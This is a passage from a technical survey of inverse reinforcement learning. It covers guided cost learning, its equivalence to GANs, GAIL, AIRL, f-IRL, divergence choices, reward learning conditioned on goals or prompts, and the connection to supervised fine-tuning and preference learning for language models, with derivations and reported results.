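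On a PR2, a two-armed research robot, they compared the method with relative-entropy learning, using the same neural-network reward for both. In one task, the robot placed a plate in a dish rack. In the other, it located a cup by camera and poured almonds into it. The score for pouring was the percentage of almonds that landed in the cup.

| Task | Relative-entropy learning | Guided cost learning, trained controller | Guided cost learning, new controller for the learned reward |
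|---|---|---|---|
| Dish placement | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

A simpler reward, quadratic in the robot's state and without a neural network, scored 0% at pouring with both methods. The drop from 84.7% to 34% shows that the sampler and the reward can differ in quality. Finn and colleagues explain that the learned reward accounts for the demonstrations only near the trajectories the sampler visited, so a controller that starts from scratch can reach states where the reward is wrong.

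Estimating the partition function $Z$ remains difficult in later work. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on guided cost learning and still estimates $Z$ by importance sampling. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) calls the partition function a key challenge and replaces the sum over all trajectories with a sum over the demonstration and a set of observed alternatives. The resulting probabilities are relative to that set, so their usefulness depends on how well the set is chosen.

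### The equivalence with a GAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two models that train against each other. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a given sample is real data. If the generator has density $q$, the best possible discriminator is $D^*=p_E/(p_E+q)$. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, observed that when $q$ is known, the discriminator only has to learn $p_E$. They used the maximum-entropy model for that part:

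$$D_\theta(\tau)=\frac{\frac1Z e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{\frac1Z e^{R_\theta(\tau)}+q(\tau)}.$$

Here $Z$ is a parameter that the discriminator learns. Let $\mu=\frac12(p_E+q)$ be an equal mixture of demonstrations and samples, and let $\tilde\mu=\frac12(\frac1Ze^{R_\theta}+q)$ be the discriminator's version of it. The usual classification loss is then, up to a constant,

$$\mathcal L_D=\log Z-\mathbb{E}_{p_E}[R_\theta]+H(q)+2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\log\tilde\mu].$$

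The proof of equivalence with guided cost learning has three parts. Setting the derivative with respect to $Z$ to zero gives

$$Z=\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{\tilde\mu(\tau)}\right],$$

which is an importance-sampling estimate of the partition function from a batch that is half demonstrations. At this value of $Z$, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_D=-\mathbb{E}_{p_E}[\nabla_\theta R_\theta]+\frac1Z\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\frac{e^{R_\theta}\,\nabla_\theta R_\theta}{\tilde\mu}\right].$$

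This matches the gradient of guided cost learning's sampled loss when the weights $1/\tilde\mu$ stay fixed during the update. Finally, if the generator minimises $\mathbb{E}_q[\log(1-D_\theta)-\log D_\theta]$, its loss simplifies to

$$\log Z-\mathbb{E}_q[R_\theta]-H(q).$$

With the correct $Z$, this is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$, the sampler gap itself.

The two equivalent algorithms both approximate maximum likelihood, and the approximation can be inaccurate. The estimate of $Z$ divides by $\tilde\mu$, which equals the real mixture $\mu$ only if the model matches the expert. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) accordingly describes the importance weights in this family of methods as biased. On the three routes with a uniform sampler and $\theta=-2$, the discriminator's best $Z$ is 0.91, while the true value is 1.27.

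The fitted reward can also depend on the sampler. If the sampler takes A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the discriminator's best toll weight is −0.47 instead of −0.69. The error arises because no toll weight fits an expert who takes B and never C, so the best compromise depends on the sampler. Once $q=p_\theta$, the discriminator outputs one half for every trajectory and its gradient is half the maximum-likelihood gradient. A joint solution for the sampler and the reward is therefore a maximum-likelihood solution, even though earlier updates may not follow the likelihood gradient.

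### Two directions of KL in one algorithm

In both guided cost learning and its GAN form, the reward is meant to minimise the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,p_\theta)$, while the sampler minimises a reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$. If both divergences reach zero, the difference in direction has no effect. In practice the sampler is often a simple controller that cannot represent $p_\theta$, so it concentrates on part of that distribution.

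Finn, Christiano and colleagues argue that this is an advantage because a flexible reward function is easier to design than an equally flexible policy. The reward can then cover everything the expert does, while the policy avoids the implausible region between two good options. A policy fitted directly by maximum likelihood would put probability on that region.

But a restricted sampler can also make the fitted reward worse. Suppose the commuter who takes the bridge on 90% of mornings has rewards $b$ for the bridge and $t$ for the tunnel, and the sampler can represent only a fixed route. Its best choice is the route with the higher reward, so the loss is $\max(b,t)-0.9b-0.1t$, which is smallest when $b=t$. The fitted model then predicts an even split, with a forward KL of 0.368, although a suitable pair of rewards would make the divergence zero.

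### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked which policy a learner ends up with if it fits a reward and then runs reinforcement learning on it. Their answer uses the occupancy measure

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi).$$

Let $\psi(c)$ be a convex penalty on the cost function $c$, and let $\psi^*(x)=\sup_c\,(x\cdot c-\psi(c))$ be its convex conjugate. Fitting a cost with this penalty and then optimising a policy for it gives the same policy as solving

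$$\min_\pi\;-H_\gamma(\pi)+\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E),$$

where $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure. If there is no penalty and the cost can be any function of state and action, $\psi^*$ is infinite unless the two measures are equal, so the policy matches the expert's exactly. This is the feature-matching problem from 2008 with a separate feature for each state and action, and the costs are its Lagrange multipliers.

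Exact matching is useless with a few demonstrations, because the sample contains almost none of the possible states and the policy would have to avoid all the others. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a penalty that depends on the expert's data, and its conjugate turns out to be the negative loss of the best classifier between the expert's state-action pairs and the learner's. Up to a constant, this is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

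$$D_{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)=\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,m)+\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(\rho_\pi+\rho_E).$$

Their algorithm, GAIL, alternates between improving the classifier and updating the policy slightly towards behaviour that the classifier mislabels as the expert's. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on multi-agent imitation, still presents GAIL as this matching problem.

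The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite when the learner omits something the expert does. For the commuter, a policy that always takes the bridge scores 0.072 and an even split scores 0.203. Between these two, GAIL would favour the bridge, as reverse KL does, while maximum likelihood would favour the even split. GAIL also discards the reward, because its discriminator does not contain the policy's density. As Finn, Christiano and colleagues point out, the cost stays implicit in the discriminator and the learner cannot recover it.

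Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs. It almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must touch a target, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. Two feature-matching methods with linear costs did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot called Ant. Although GAIL generally needed fewer demonstrations than cloning, it needed about as much interaction with the simulator as training the expert from the true reward had taken.

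### Why matching occupancy measures is weaker

An occupancy measure discards the order of the steps and any connection between them. Suppose a commuter takes the bridge both ways on half of all days and the tunnel both ways on the other half. A learner that tosses a coin before each trip has the same occupancy measure, since each route accounts for half the morning trips and half the evening trips. But on half of its days the learner takes a different route each way, which the commuter never does, and the forward KL between the trajectory distributions is log 2, or 0.693. The two have the same expected score under any reward that adds up over steps, but the commuter scores higher under a reward for using the same route both ways.

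Ho and Ermon cite a theorem that limits this objection. Among policies that depend only on the current state, each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. The theorem does not cover the commuter, whose evening choice depends on the morning's. The causal model's soft-optimal policies depend only on the current state too, so maximum likelihood would also produce the coin-tossing learner. For this learner, the trajectory KL is still 0.693, while the occupancy divergence is zero.

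A near match is weaker even for experts without memory. For episodes of fixed length, drawing one random step from a trajectory turns the trajectory distribution into the normalised occupancy measure. Discarding information cannot increase a KL divergence, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\,\|\,\rho_\pi)\le\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,p_\pi).$$

The difference between the KL over trajectories and the KL over occupancy measures can grow with the horizon. If an expert takes the bridge with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.8, independently on each of 100 mornings, the KL between occupancy measures is 0.037 and the KL between trajectories is 3.67. Matching only the states that a policy visits is an even weaker condition than matching occupancy measures, because different actions can lead to the same pattern of visits.

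### Which divergence the algorithms minimise

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, compared the methods through f-divergences, which have the form $D_f(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_q[f(p/q)]$ for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(u)=u\log u$ gives forward KL, and $f(u)=-\log u$ gives reverse KL. Their algorithm f-MAX trains a policy to minimise such a divergence between occupancy measures. It does not work for forward KL, so they proposed a separate method, FAIRL, for that case. The table combines their classification with that of Ni and colleagues.

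| Method | What it compares | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | actions, in the states the expert visits | forward KL |
| Maximum-entropy learning, guided cost learning | trajectories | forward KL |
| GAIL | occupancy measures | Jensen–Shannon |
| f-MAX | occupancy measures | f-divergences other than forward KL |
| FAIRL | occupancy measures | forward KL |
| f-IRL | state frequencies | any f-divergence |

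As explained earlier, the first two rows have the same objective and differ only in which policies they allow.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), introduced in 2018, applies the density-based discriminator to single steps. Researchers disagree about which divergence it minimises. Ghasemipour and colleagues derive a reverse KL between occupancy measures, but Ni and colleagues reject this and classify AIRL as a biased approximation to forward KL between trajectories. In *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, Arenz and Neumann (2020) find that AIRL's gradient equals the maximum-likelihood gradient only once the policy already matches the expert, so the likelihood argument cannot show that the method converges.

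Arenz and Neumann justify AIRL differently. An adversarial method for reverse KL gives each action the reward $\log(\rho_E/\rho_{\pi})$, which is valid only near the current policy $\pi$. Suppose the commuter's imitator takes the bridge with probability 0.99. The reward is −0.095 for the bridge and 2.303 for the tunnel, so a full optimisation would switch to the tunnel every morning and raise the reverse KL from 0.071 to 2.303. Arenz and Neumann add the old policy's $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ to the reward, along with an entropy bonus for the new policy. The rewards become log 0.9 and log 0.1, and the soft-optimal response matches the expert's nine-to-one split in one step. In general, their objective gives an upper bound on the reverse KL, and any policy that improves the objective also reduces the reverse KL, provided the discriminator is optimal. They show that AIRL optimises this bound, so on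 their account it is a reverse-KL method that does not need small policy steps.

f-IRL goes back to fitting a reward. Ni and colleagues derive the gradient of any f-divergence between the state frequencies of the expert and the soft-optimal agent. It is a covariance, across the agent's trajectories, between the derivatives of the reward and a function of the ratio $\rho_E(s)/\rho_\theta(s)$. In effect, the update raises the reward of trajectories through states that the expert visits more often than the agent. The derivation takes the path model as the soft-optimal distribution, so the gradient is exact only where the two coincide, as they do with deterministic dynamics and a fixed start.

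### Comparative experiments

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argued in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that the direction of the divergence matters in practice, and they recommended reverse KL. When experts solve a task in several ways, they said, copying any one way is usually enough, but both GAIL and cloning often blend the different ways into a policy that fails. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested a related explanation for the success of adversarial methods by comparing AIRL with FAIRL on simulated walking and running robots. The scores below are average returns over three training runs, each using four demonstrations with only every twentieth step kept.

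| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| AIRL | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |

With 32 demonstrations, cloning still scored only 872, 147, 726 and 2,253. FAIRL and cloning both use forward KL, so Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that the advantage over cloning comes from matching the states the expert visits, not from the direction of KL.

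Two details weaken this inference. AIRL and FAIRL train in the simulator and cloning does not, so the methods differ in available information as well as in objective. FAIRL's updates also may not reduce forward KL. Its reward is $-u\log u$, where $u=\rho_E/\rho_\pi$, and the average of this reward is minus the forward KL, but a policy update treats the reward as fixed. If the expert takes the bridge with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.8, the reward is −0.13 for the bridge and 0.35 for the tunnel, which pushes the learner away from the expert.

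Ni and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the same four kinds of robot with a single demonstration. They report each policy's return as a fraction of the expert's, also averaged over three runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AIRL | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| f-MAX, reverse KL | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
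| Maximum-entropy learning | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| f-IRL, forward KL | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| f-IRL, reverse KL | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| f-IRL, Jensen–Shannon | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

AIRL failed here despite extensive tuning, although it had come close to the best scores in the earlier study. The two studies used different versions of AIRL. Ni and colleagues note that the earlier version learned only a policy, while theirs also had to learn a reward that depends only on the state. When implementations differ this much, it is risky to attribute a method's score to its divergence.

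The original trajectory-level objective performed well once a modern reinforcement learning algorithm was used to train the policy. It nearly equalled f-IRL on three robots, and with 16 demonstrations it reached 0.81 on Ant, against 0.84 for the forward-KL version of f-IRL. The three versions of f-IRL were within 0.02 of each other on every robot except Ant. Neither study tests Ke and colleagues' claim directly, because the demonstrations for each robot came from a policy trained on a single running task. Ghasemipour and colleagues acknowledge that settling the question of KL direction would require experts who solve the same task in several different ways.

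## Conditioning on a known goal, task label or prompt (2018 to 2026)

Demonstrations often come from several tasks. A driver's trips have different destinations, a robot may learn both to open drawers and to stack blocks, and a language model trains on answers to many different prompts. Suppose that each demonstration has a label $g$ for its destination, task or prompt, which identifies the reward that applies to it.

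### A log-partition for every label

The label selects a reward $R_\theta(\tau,g)$. With deterministic dynamics and a fixed start, the model for one label is

$$p_\theta(\tau\mid g)=\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau,g)}}{Z_\theta(g)},\qquad Z_\theta(g)=\sum_{\tau}e^{R_\theta(\tau,g)},$$

where the sum covers the trajectories available under that label. The learner minimises the forward KL for each label, averaged over the labels in proportion to how often the expert faces them:

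$$\mathbb{E}_{p_E(g)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_E(\tau\mid g)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tau\mid g))\big]=-H_E(\tau\mid g)-\mathbb{E}_{p_E}[R_\theta(\tau,g)]+\mathbb{E}_{p_E(g)}[\log Z_\theta(g)].$$

The first term contains the expert's entropy within each label, averaged over labels, and does not depend on $\theta$. The last term depends on $\theta$ and includes a separate log-partition for each label. With random dynamics, the soft value at the start, computed under the reward for label $g$, replaces $\log Z_\theta(g)$.

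An example shows what goes wrong without the separate constants. A driver makes one trip in ten to the office and nine in ten to the airport. The office has the three routes used earlier, with 0, 1 and 1 tolls. The driver takes the free route on half of the office trips and each toll route on a quarter. The airport is across a toll bridge, so both routes to it have one toll, and the driver uses them equally. The constants are $Z(\text{office})=1+2e^\theta$ and $Z(\text{airport})=2e^\theta$. On airport trips the factor $e^\theta$ cancels, so each route has probability one half for any $\theta$. The fit therefore depends only on the office trips, which give $\theta=-0.693$, and the model matches the driver's route frequencies exactly for both destinations.

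Now suppose the learner normalises once, over all five combinations of destination and route, so that the constant is $1+4e^\theta$. The driver pays an average of 0.95 tolls per trip, and matching this average requires $\theta=\log 4.75=1.56$. The driver now appears to like tolls, and the model predicts the free route on only 10% of office trips. Normalising once treats the destination as something the driver chose for its tolls. This is the same mistake as treating an icy morning as a choice, because a known label works like a part of the starting state that never changes. Dropping the log-partitions altogether is worse, because the objective becomes a constant minus $0.95\,\theta$, which falls without limit as $\theta$ grows.

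*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* also gives each goal its own partition function and averages the divergence over goals. The printed formula minimises over one goal $g'$ outside that average, which would fit a single model to every goal. The intended problem is presumably to choose $g'$ separately for each $g$.

### When the average is a joint KL

The averaged objective looks different from the trajectory KL of earlier sections, but it is an ordinary KL between distributions over pairs of labels and trajectories. Let the model draw labels from $q(g)$ and then trajectories from $p_\theta(\tau\mid g)$. Both joint distributions factor into a label part and a trajectory part, so the logarithm of their ratio splits in two:

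$$\log\frac{p_E(g)\,p_E(\tau\mid g)}{q(g)\,p_\theta(\tau\mid g)}=\log\frac{p_E(g)}{q(g)}+\log\frac{p_E(\tau\mid g)}{p_\theta(\tau\mid g)}.$$

Averaging over the expert's labels and trajectories gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(g,\tau)\,\|\,q(g)\,p_\theta(\tau\mid g)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(g)\,\|\,q(g)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{p_E(g)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_E(\tau\mid g)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tau\mid g))\big].$$

If the expert and the model have the same label distribution, the first term on the right is zero and the joint KL equals the average. Otherwise the joint KL is larger by the divergence between the two label distributions. For example, if the driver goes to the airport nine times in ten but the model gives the office and the airport equal probability, the difference is 0.368 nats. This extra term does not affect the fitted reward, because it is the same for every $\theta$.

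It does harm when $q$ depends on $\theta$, as it did with the single constant. That model implies label probabilities proportional to $Z_\theta(g)$. At the correct weight of −0.693, it gives the airport a probability of only one third, and the joint KL is 0.704, all of it from the labels. At a weight of 1.56, the joint KL falls to 0.463, but the divergence on office trips rises from zero to 0.533. The fit predicts routes less accurately because it also has to predict destinations, which the task did not require.

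If we instead split the same joint KL with the trajectory first, we get a separate term for inferring the label, which matters when the labels are missing.

### What it costs to ignore the labels

A learner could also discard the labels and fit one distribution $q(\tau)$ to everything. Multiplying and dividing by the expert's overall trajectory distribution, $p_E(\tau)=\sum_g p_E(g)\,p_E(\tau\mid g)$, gives the cost:

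$$\mathbb{E}_{p_E(g)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_E(\tau\mid g)\,\|\,q(\tau))\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p_E}\Big[\log\frac{p_E(\tau\mid g)}{p_E(\tau)}\Big]}_{I(g;\tau)}+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(\tau)\,\|\,q(\tau)\big).$$

The first term is the mutual information between label and trajectory. It measures how much knowing the label helps predict what the expert will do, and no choice of $q$ can reduce it.

Suppose there are two equally likely goals and the expert always takes one route to the first and another route to the second. A pooled model that gives each route probability one half matches the overall frequencies, so the second term is zero. But given the goal, the expert's route is certain, while the model gives it probability one half, so the average divergence is log 2, or 0.693 nats. If the expert instead takes the usual route to each goal 90% of the time and the other goal's route 10% of the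 time, the label is less informative and the average divergence falls to 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. If behaviour doesn't depend on the label, pooling adds nothing to the divergence. The mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the labels, so with ten equally likely tasks it adds at most log 10, or 2.303 nats.

A learner cannot detect this loss without the labels, because the divergence between the pooled model and the unlabelled demonstrations is zero. The 0.693 nats appear only when we compare routes to a particular destination.

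The second term may not reach zero either, because each expert in a mixture keeps one goal throughout a trajectory, and a policy that sees only the current state cannot use earlier actions to infer that goal. The commuter in the earlier example takes the bridge both ways on half of all days and the tunnel both ways on the other half. If a label identifies the kind of day, a pooled policy that chooses either route with equal probability on each trip gives the correct pair of routes a probability of one quarter, so its average divergence is log 4, or 1.386. Half of that is mutual information, and the other half comes from the policy's lack of memory.

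### Sharing a reward across labels

With separate weights for every label, the averaged objective breaks up into unrelated problems, and a task with three demonstrations gets a reward fitted to three demonstrations. The alternative is to share the weights. Let $R_\theta(\tau,g)=\theta\cdot f(\tau,g)$, where the label may change the features, the available trajectories, or both. The gradient is then

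$$\mathbb{E}_{p_E(g)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(\tau\mid g)}[f(\tau,g)]-\mathbb{E}_{p_E(\tau\mid g)}[f(\tau,g)]\Big].$$

At the best fit, the features match on average over the labels, but not necessarily within each one. If the driver minds tolls on private trips and ignores them on business trips, a shared toll weight will predict too many tolls on private trips and too few on business trips, and some divergence will remain.

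The objective is still convex for linear rewards. Its curvature is the feature covariance within each label, averaged over labels, so differences between labels do not contribute to it. The airport trips above are 90% of the data but provide no information about the toll weight, because every route to the airport has the same number of tolls.

This also determines when a shared reward extends to a label absent from training. Suppose $v$ is a change of weights for which $v\cdot f(\tau,g)$ is the same on every trajectory of a given training label, though it may differ between labels. Adding $v$ to $\theta$ multiplies each trajectory's weight and $Z_\theta(g)$ by the same factor, so no training distribution changes and $v$ cannot be detected from the data. The predictions change on a new label where $v\cdot f$ varies between trajectories. For example, someone who watched only airport trips could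 give tolls any weight, and so could predict that drivers take the free route to the office almost never, almost always or anything in between. If no undetectable change alters the predictions on the new label, and the expert's true weights are in the class and apply there too, then the population fit predicts the expert's behaviour on that label exactly. The learner still has to compute the new label's partition function or solve its reinforcement learning problem.

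The 2008 taxi study shared its weights across destinations in this way. The road network had over a hundred times as many segments as training trips, so the great majority of segments were never a destination in training. A table with a separate reward for each destination would have had no data to learn from for most addresses in Pittsburgh.

The dynamics may also depend on the label. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes factories that run in several operating modes, with different feed materials, set-points or equipment sizes, each with its own near-optimal controller. It trains a single controller on historical records from all the modes, with the mode as an extra input. The case studies are a stirred-tank reactor and a bioreactor that receives its feed in stages. The paper treats the mode as a hidden variable, but if the modes are known,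 the objective is the one above. The transition probabilities then cancel in the forward KL only if the model uses the dynamics of the same mode as the demonstration. The paper stresses that the dynamics differ between modes, yet its formula for generating trajectories uses one transition law for all of them. Under such a model, part of the divergence would come from the mismatch in dynamics, which changing the reward could not remove.

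### Prompts as labels

Language models fit this framework unusually well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process in which the starting state is the prompt, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the new state is the old text with that token appended. For example, adding "is" to "The color of the sky" always produces "The color of the sky is". The decision process lacks only a reward, which has to come from data.

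When transitions are deterministic and the learner normalises separately for each prompt, the path model and the causal model are the same, and $\log Z$ for a prompt is its soft value. Likelihood and min-max fitting then agree even on a finite sample, by Theorem 3.1 of *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The gap between occupancy measures and trajectories also narrows, because each state contains the whole text so far and a completed text determines every step that led to it. All this applies to single answers, but in a conversation the user's next message is a random transition.

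Fine-tuning starts from a model that already writes fluently, so the usual objective rewards good answers and penalises departures from that reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$ and a completion $y$, the policy that maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_\theta(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\theta(x)},\qquad Z_\theta(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta},$$

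as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out in a tutorial. The reference model is the base measure of the 2008 theory, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it holds the policy back. Fitting the reward to demonstrations minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,p_\theta)\big]=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]-\tfrac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r_\theta(x,y)]+\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_\theta(x)],$$

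where $\pi_E$ is the distribution of the demonstrators' answers. The penalty that defines the policy is a reverse KL towards the reference model, while the fit to the demonstrations is a forward KL.

Suppose the only feature is politeness, with reward $\theta$ for a polite answer and $\beta=1$. The reference model is polite 50% of the time on one prompt and 10% of the time on another. If the demonstrators are polite in 90% of their answers to the first prompt, the fitted reward has $e^\theta=9$. The normalising constant $Z$ is then 5 for the first prompt and 1.8 for the second, and the same reward predicts polite answers to the second prompt 50% of the time. If the demonstrators are in fact polite 90% of the time on both prompts, no single $\theta$ fits both. When the prompts are equally common, the best compromise predicts polite answers 98% of the time on the first and 82% on the second,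 leaving an average KL divergence of 0.048 nats.

For real text, nobody can compute $Z_\theta(x)$ by enumeration. Zeng and colleagues mention that Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which gives about $10^{510}$ possible completions of 100 tokens. Three methods avoid this enumeration. The first samples from the current policy and alternates between updating the reward and the policy, as in the adversarial methods of the previous section. The second uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. If a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ for the same prompt, the standard Bradley–Terry model of that choice depends only on $r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y')$, so the prompt's constant cancels. The constant remains in the likelihood of a demonstration, because a demonstration is a choice from all possible answers. The third method writes the reward as $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy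 $\pi_\theta$. $Z_\theta(x)$ is then the sum of that policy's probabilities, which is always one.

### Supervised fine-tuning as forward KL

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to give high probability to each token of a demonstrated answer, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. This is behavioural cloning, and at the population level it minimises the forward KL from the demonstrators to the model, averaged over prompts. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stated this link early and used it to explain why fine-tuned models spread their probability over everything in the demonstrations. In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) reach the same training loss whether they start from whole completions or next-token choices, which follows from the per-step form of the forward KL.

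Zeng and colleagues describe inverse reinforcement learning as the same objective with the added constraint that the policy must be optimal for some reward in the class. Which policies this excludes depends on the class. If the reward can be any function of prompt and completion, the constraint excludes no policy with the same support as the reference model, and fitting a reward gives the same result as fine-tuning directly. In the politeness example, the constraint excluded some policies because one number had to fit both prompts.

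### Does an explicit reward add anything?

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) give a detailed case for doubting that learning a reward first helps. A reward model learns from the same data as a policy would, and by the data processing inequality, an intermediate step can lose information but cannot add any. Samples from the model's own policy add no information about people's preferences either. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reward class contains exactly the log-probabilities of the available policies, then learning a reward from preferences and optimising it returns the maximum-likelihood policy, provided both steps reach their optimum.

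One of their theorems concerns demonstrations directly. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) trains a model to prefer each demonstrated answer to an answer the model has just written. In a version with a linear loss, the gradient is the fine-tuning gradient plus a term from the model's own samples. That term is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

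The samples estimate a partition function that is always one, so on average they have no effect. The theorem does not cover the usual version of SPIN, whose logistic loss weights the examples unequally.

Yet the same researchers found that training a reward model first helped in practice. They trained Pythia language models to summarise posts from human preferences. One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fitted the policy directly to the preferences. The two-stage method trained a reward model on the same preferences, sampled 25 summaries per prompt, and ran DPO on the summaries the reward model ranked highest and lowest. Both methods used the same starting checkpoint, optimiser and optimiser settings, but GPT-4o judged the two-stage method's summaries to be better. Adding prompts to make the training set nearly three times as large barely helped, which counts against the idea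 that more samples simply make the optimisation easier.

Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If training tends to find simple reward functions, the two-stage method searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, a much smaller set than all policies. As evidence, they report that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries almost as well as one as large as the policy. This fits the theory above, because a bias towards simple rewards restricts the reward class. But these experiments used preferences, and the argument extends to demonstrations only by analogy.

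Zeng and colleagues give a different reason to expect a benefit. When a cloned policy makes a mistake, it can reach states that the demonstrations do not cover and make more mistakes there, whereas a reward still gives a policy an objective in those states. This argument is weaker for text than for driving. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a model that only appends tokens cannot undo an error, so it learns less from practising with its own mistakes. They use this to explain why sampling from the model during training brought only minimal gains in task performance, although it made the outputs more varied.

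Their main experiments compare ordinary fine-tuning with inverse soft Q-learning, a method that represents the reward through a value function. They rewrote its loss for each token as

$$-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\big(\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2.$$

The first term is the fine-tuning loss. The bracket is the reward that the policy and the value function $V$ together imply for the token, so $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large rewards. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives back fine-tuning, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of the penalty.

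The team trained T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on news summaries and school mathematics problems, and a PaLM 2 model on mathematics, summaries and a translation set of 285 million examples. The penalised loss improved task performance slightly and output diversity more. On the smallest subsets of the news data, fine-tuning overfitted badly, but training with the penalised loss did not. The method added little training time when it used only the fixed dataset. An update of the smallest T5 model took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for fine-tuning. Sampling from the model would have added another 443 milliseconds. GAIL, the adversarial method, took 451 milliseconds per update and was very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

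They also tested whether the rewards reflected answer quality by correlating the total reward of sampled answers with standard quality scores. For this test, samples from the model made up a tenth of the training data.

| Task and quality score | Correlation, with the penalty | Correlation, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, word overlap with a reference (ROUGE-1) | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation, phrase overlap with a reference (BLEU) | 0.43 | −0.05 |
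| Mathematics, correct final answer (with calculator) | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The left-hand figures suggest that the method finds a usable signal of quality in demonstrations alone, though the signal is weak for mathematics, where only the final number counts. The right-hand column is less informative than it looks, because a reward computed from a model's scores depends on arbitrary constants. Adding a constant to all of the scores in a state changes $V$ there but not the policy, so the fine-tuning loss does not determine these constants.

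### Rewards from the difference between two models

Several later methods extract a reward from fine-tuning. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that fine-tuning is equivalent to an undiscounted form of inverse soft Q-learning with no penalty on the reward. The fine-tuned model's log-probabilities therefore serve as a reward for each token, like the log-policy rewards described earlier. The paper also bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy, but that proof needs a strongly convex penalty on the reward. Because the equivalence assumes no penalty, the bound does not seem to apply to fine-tuning, the case that motivates it.

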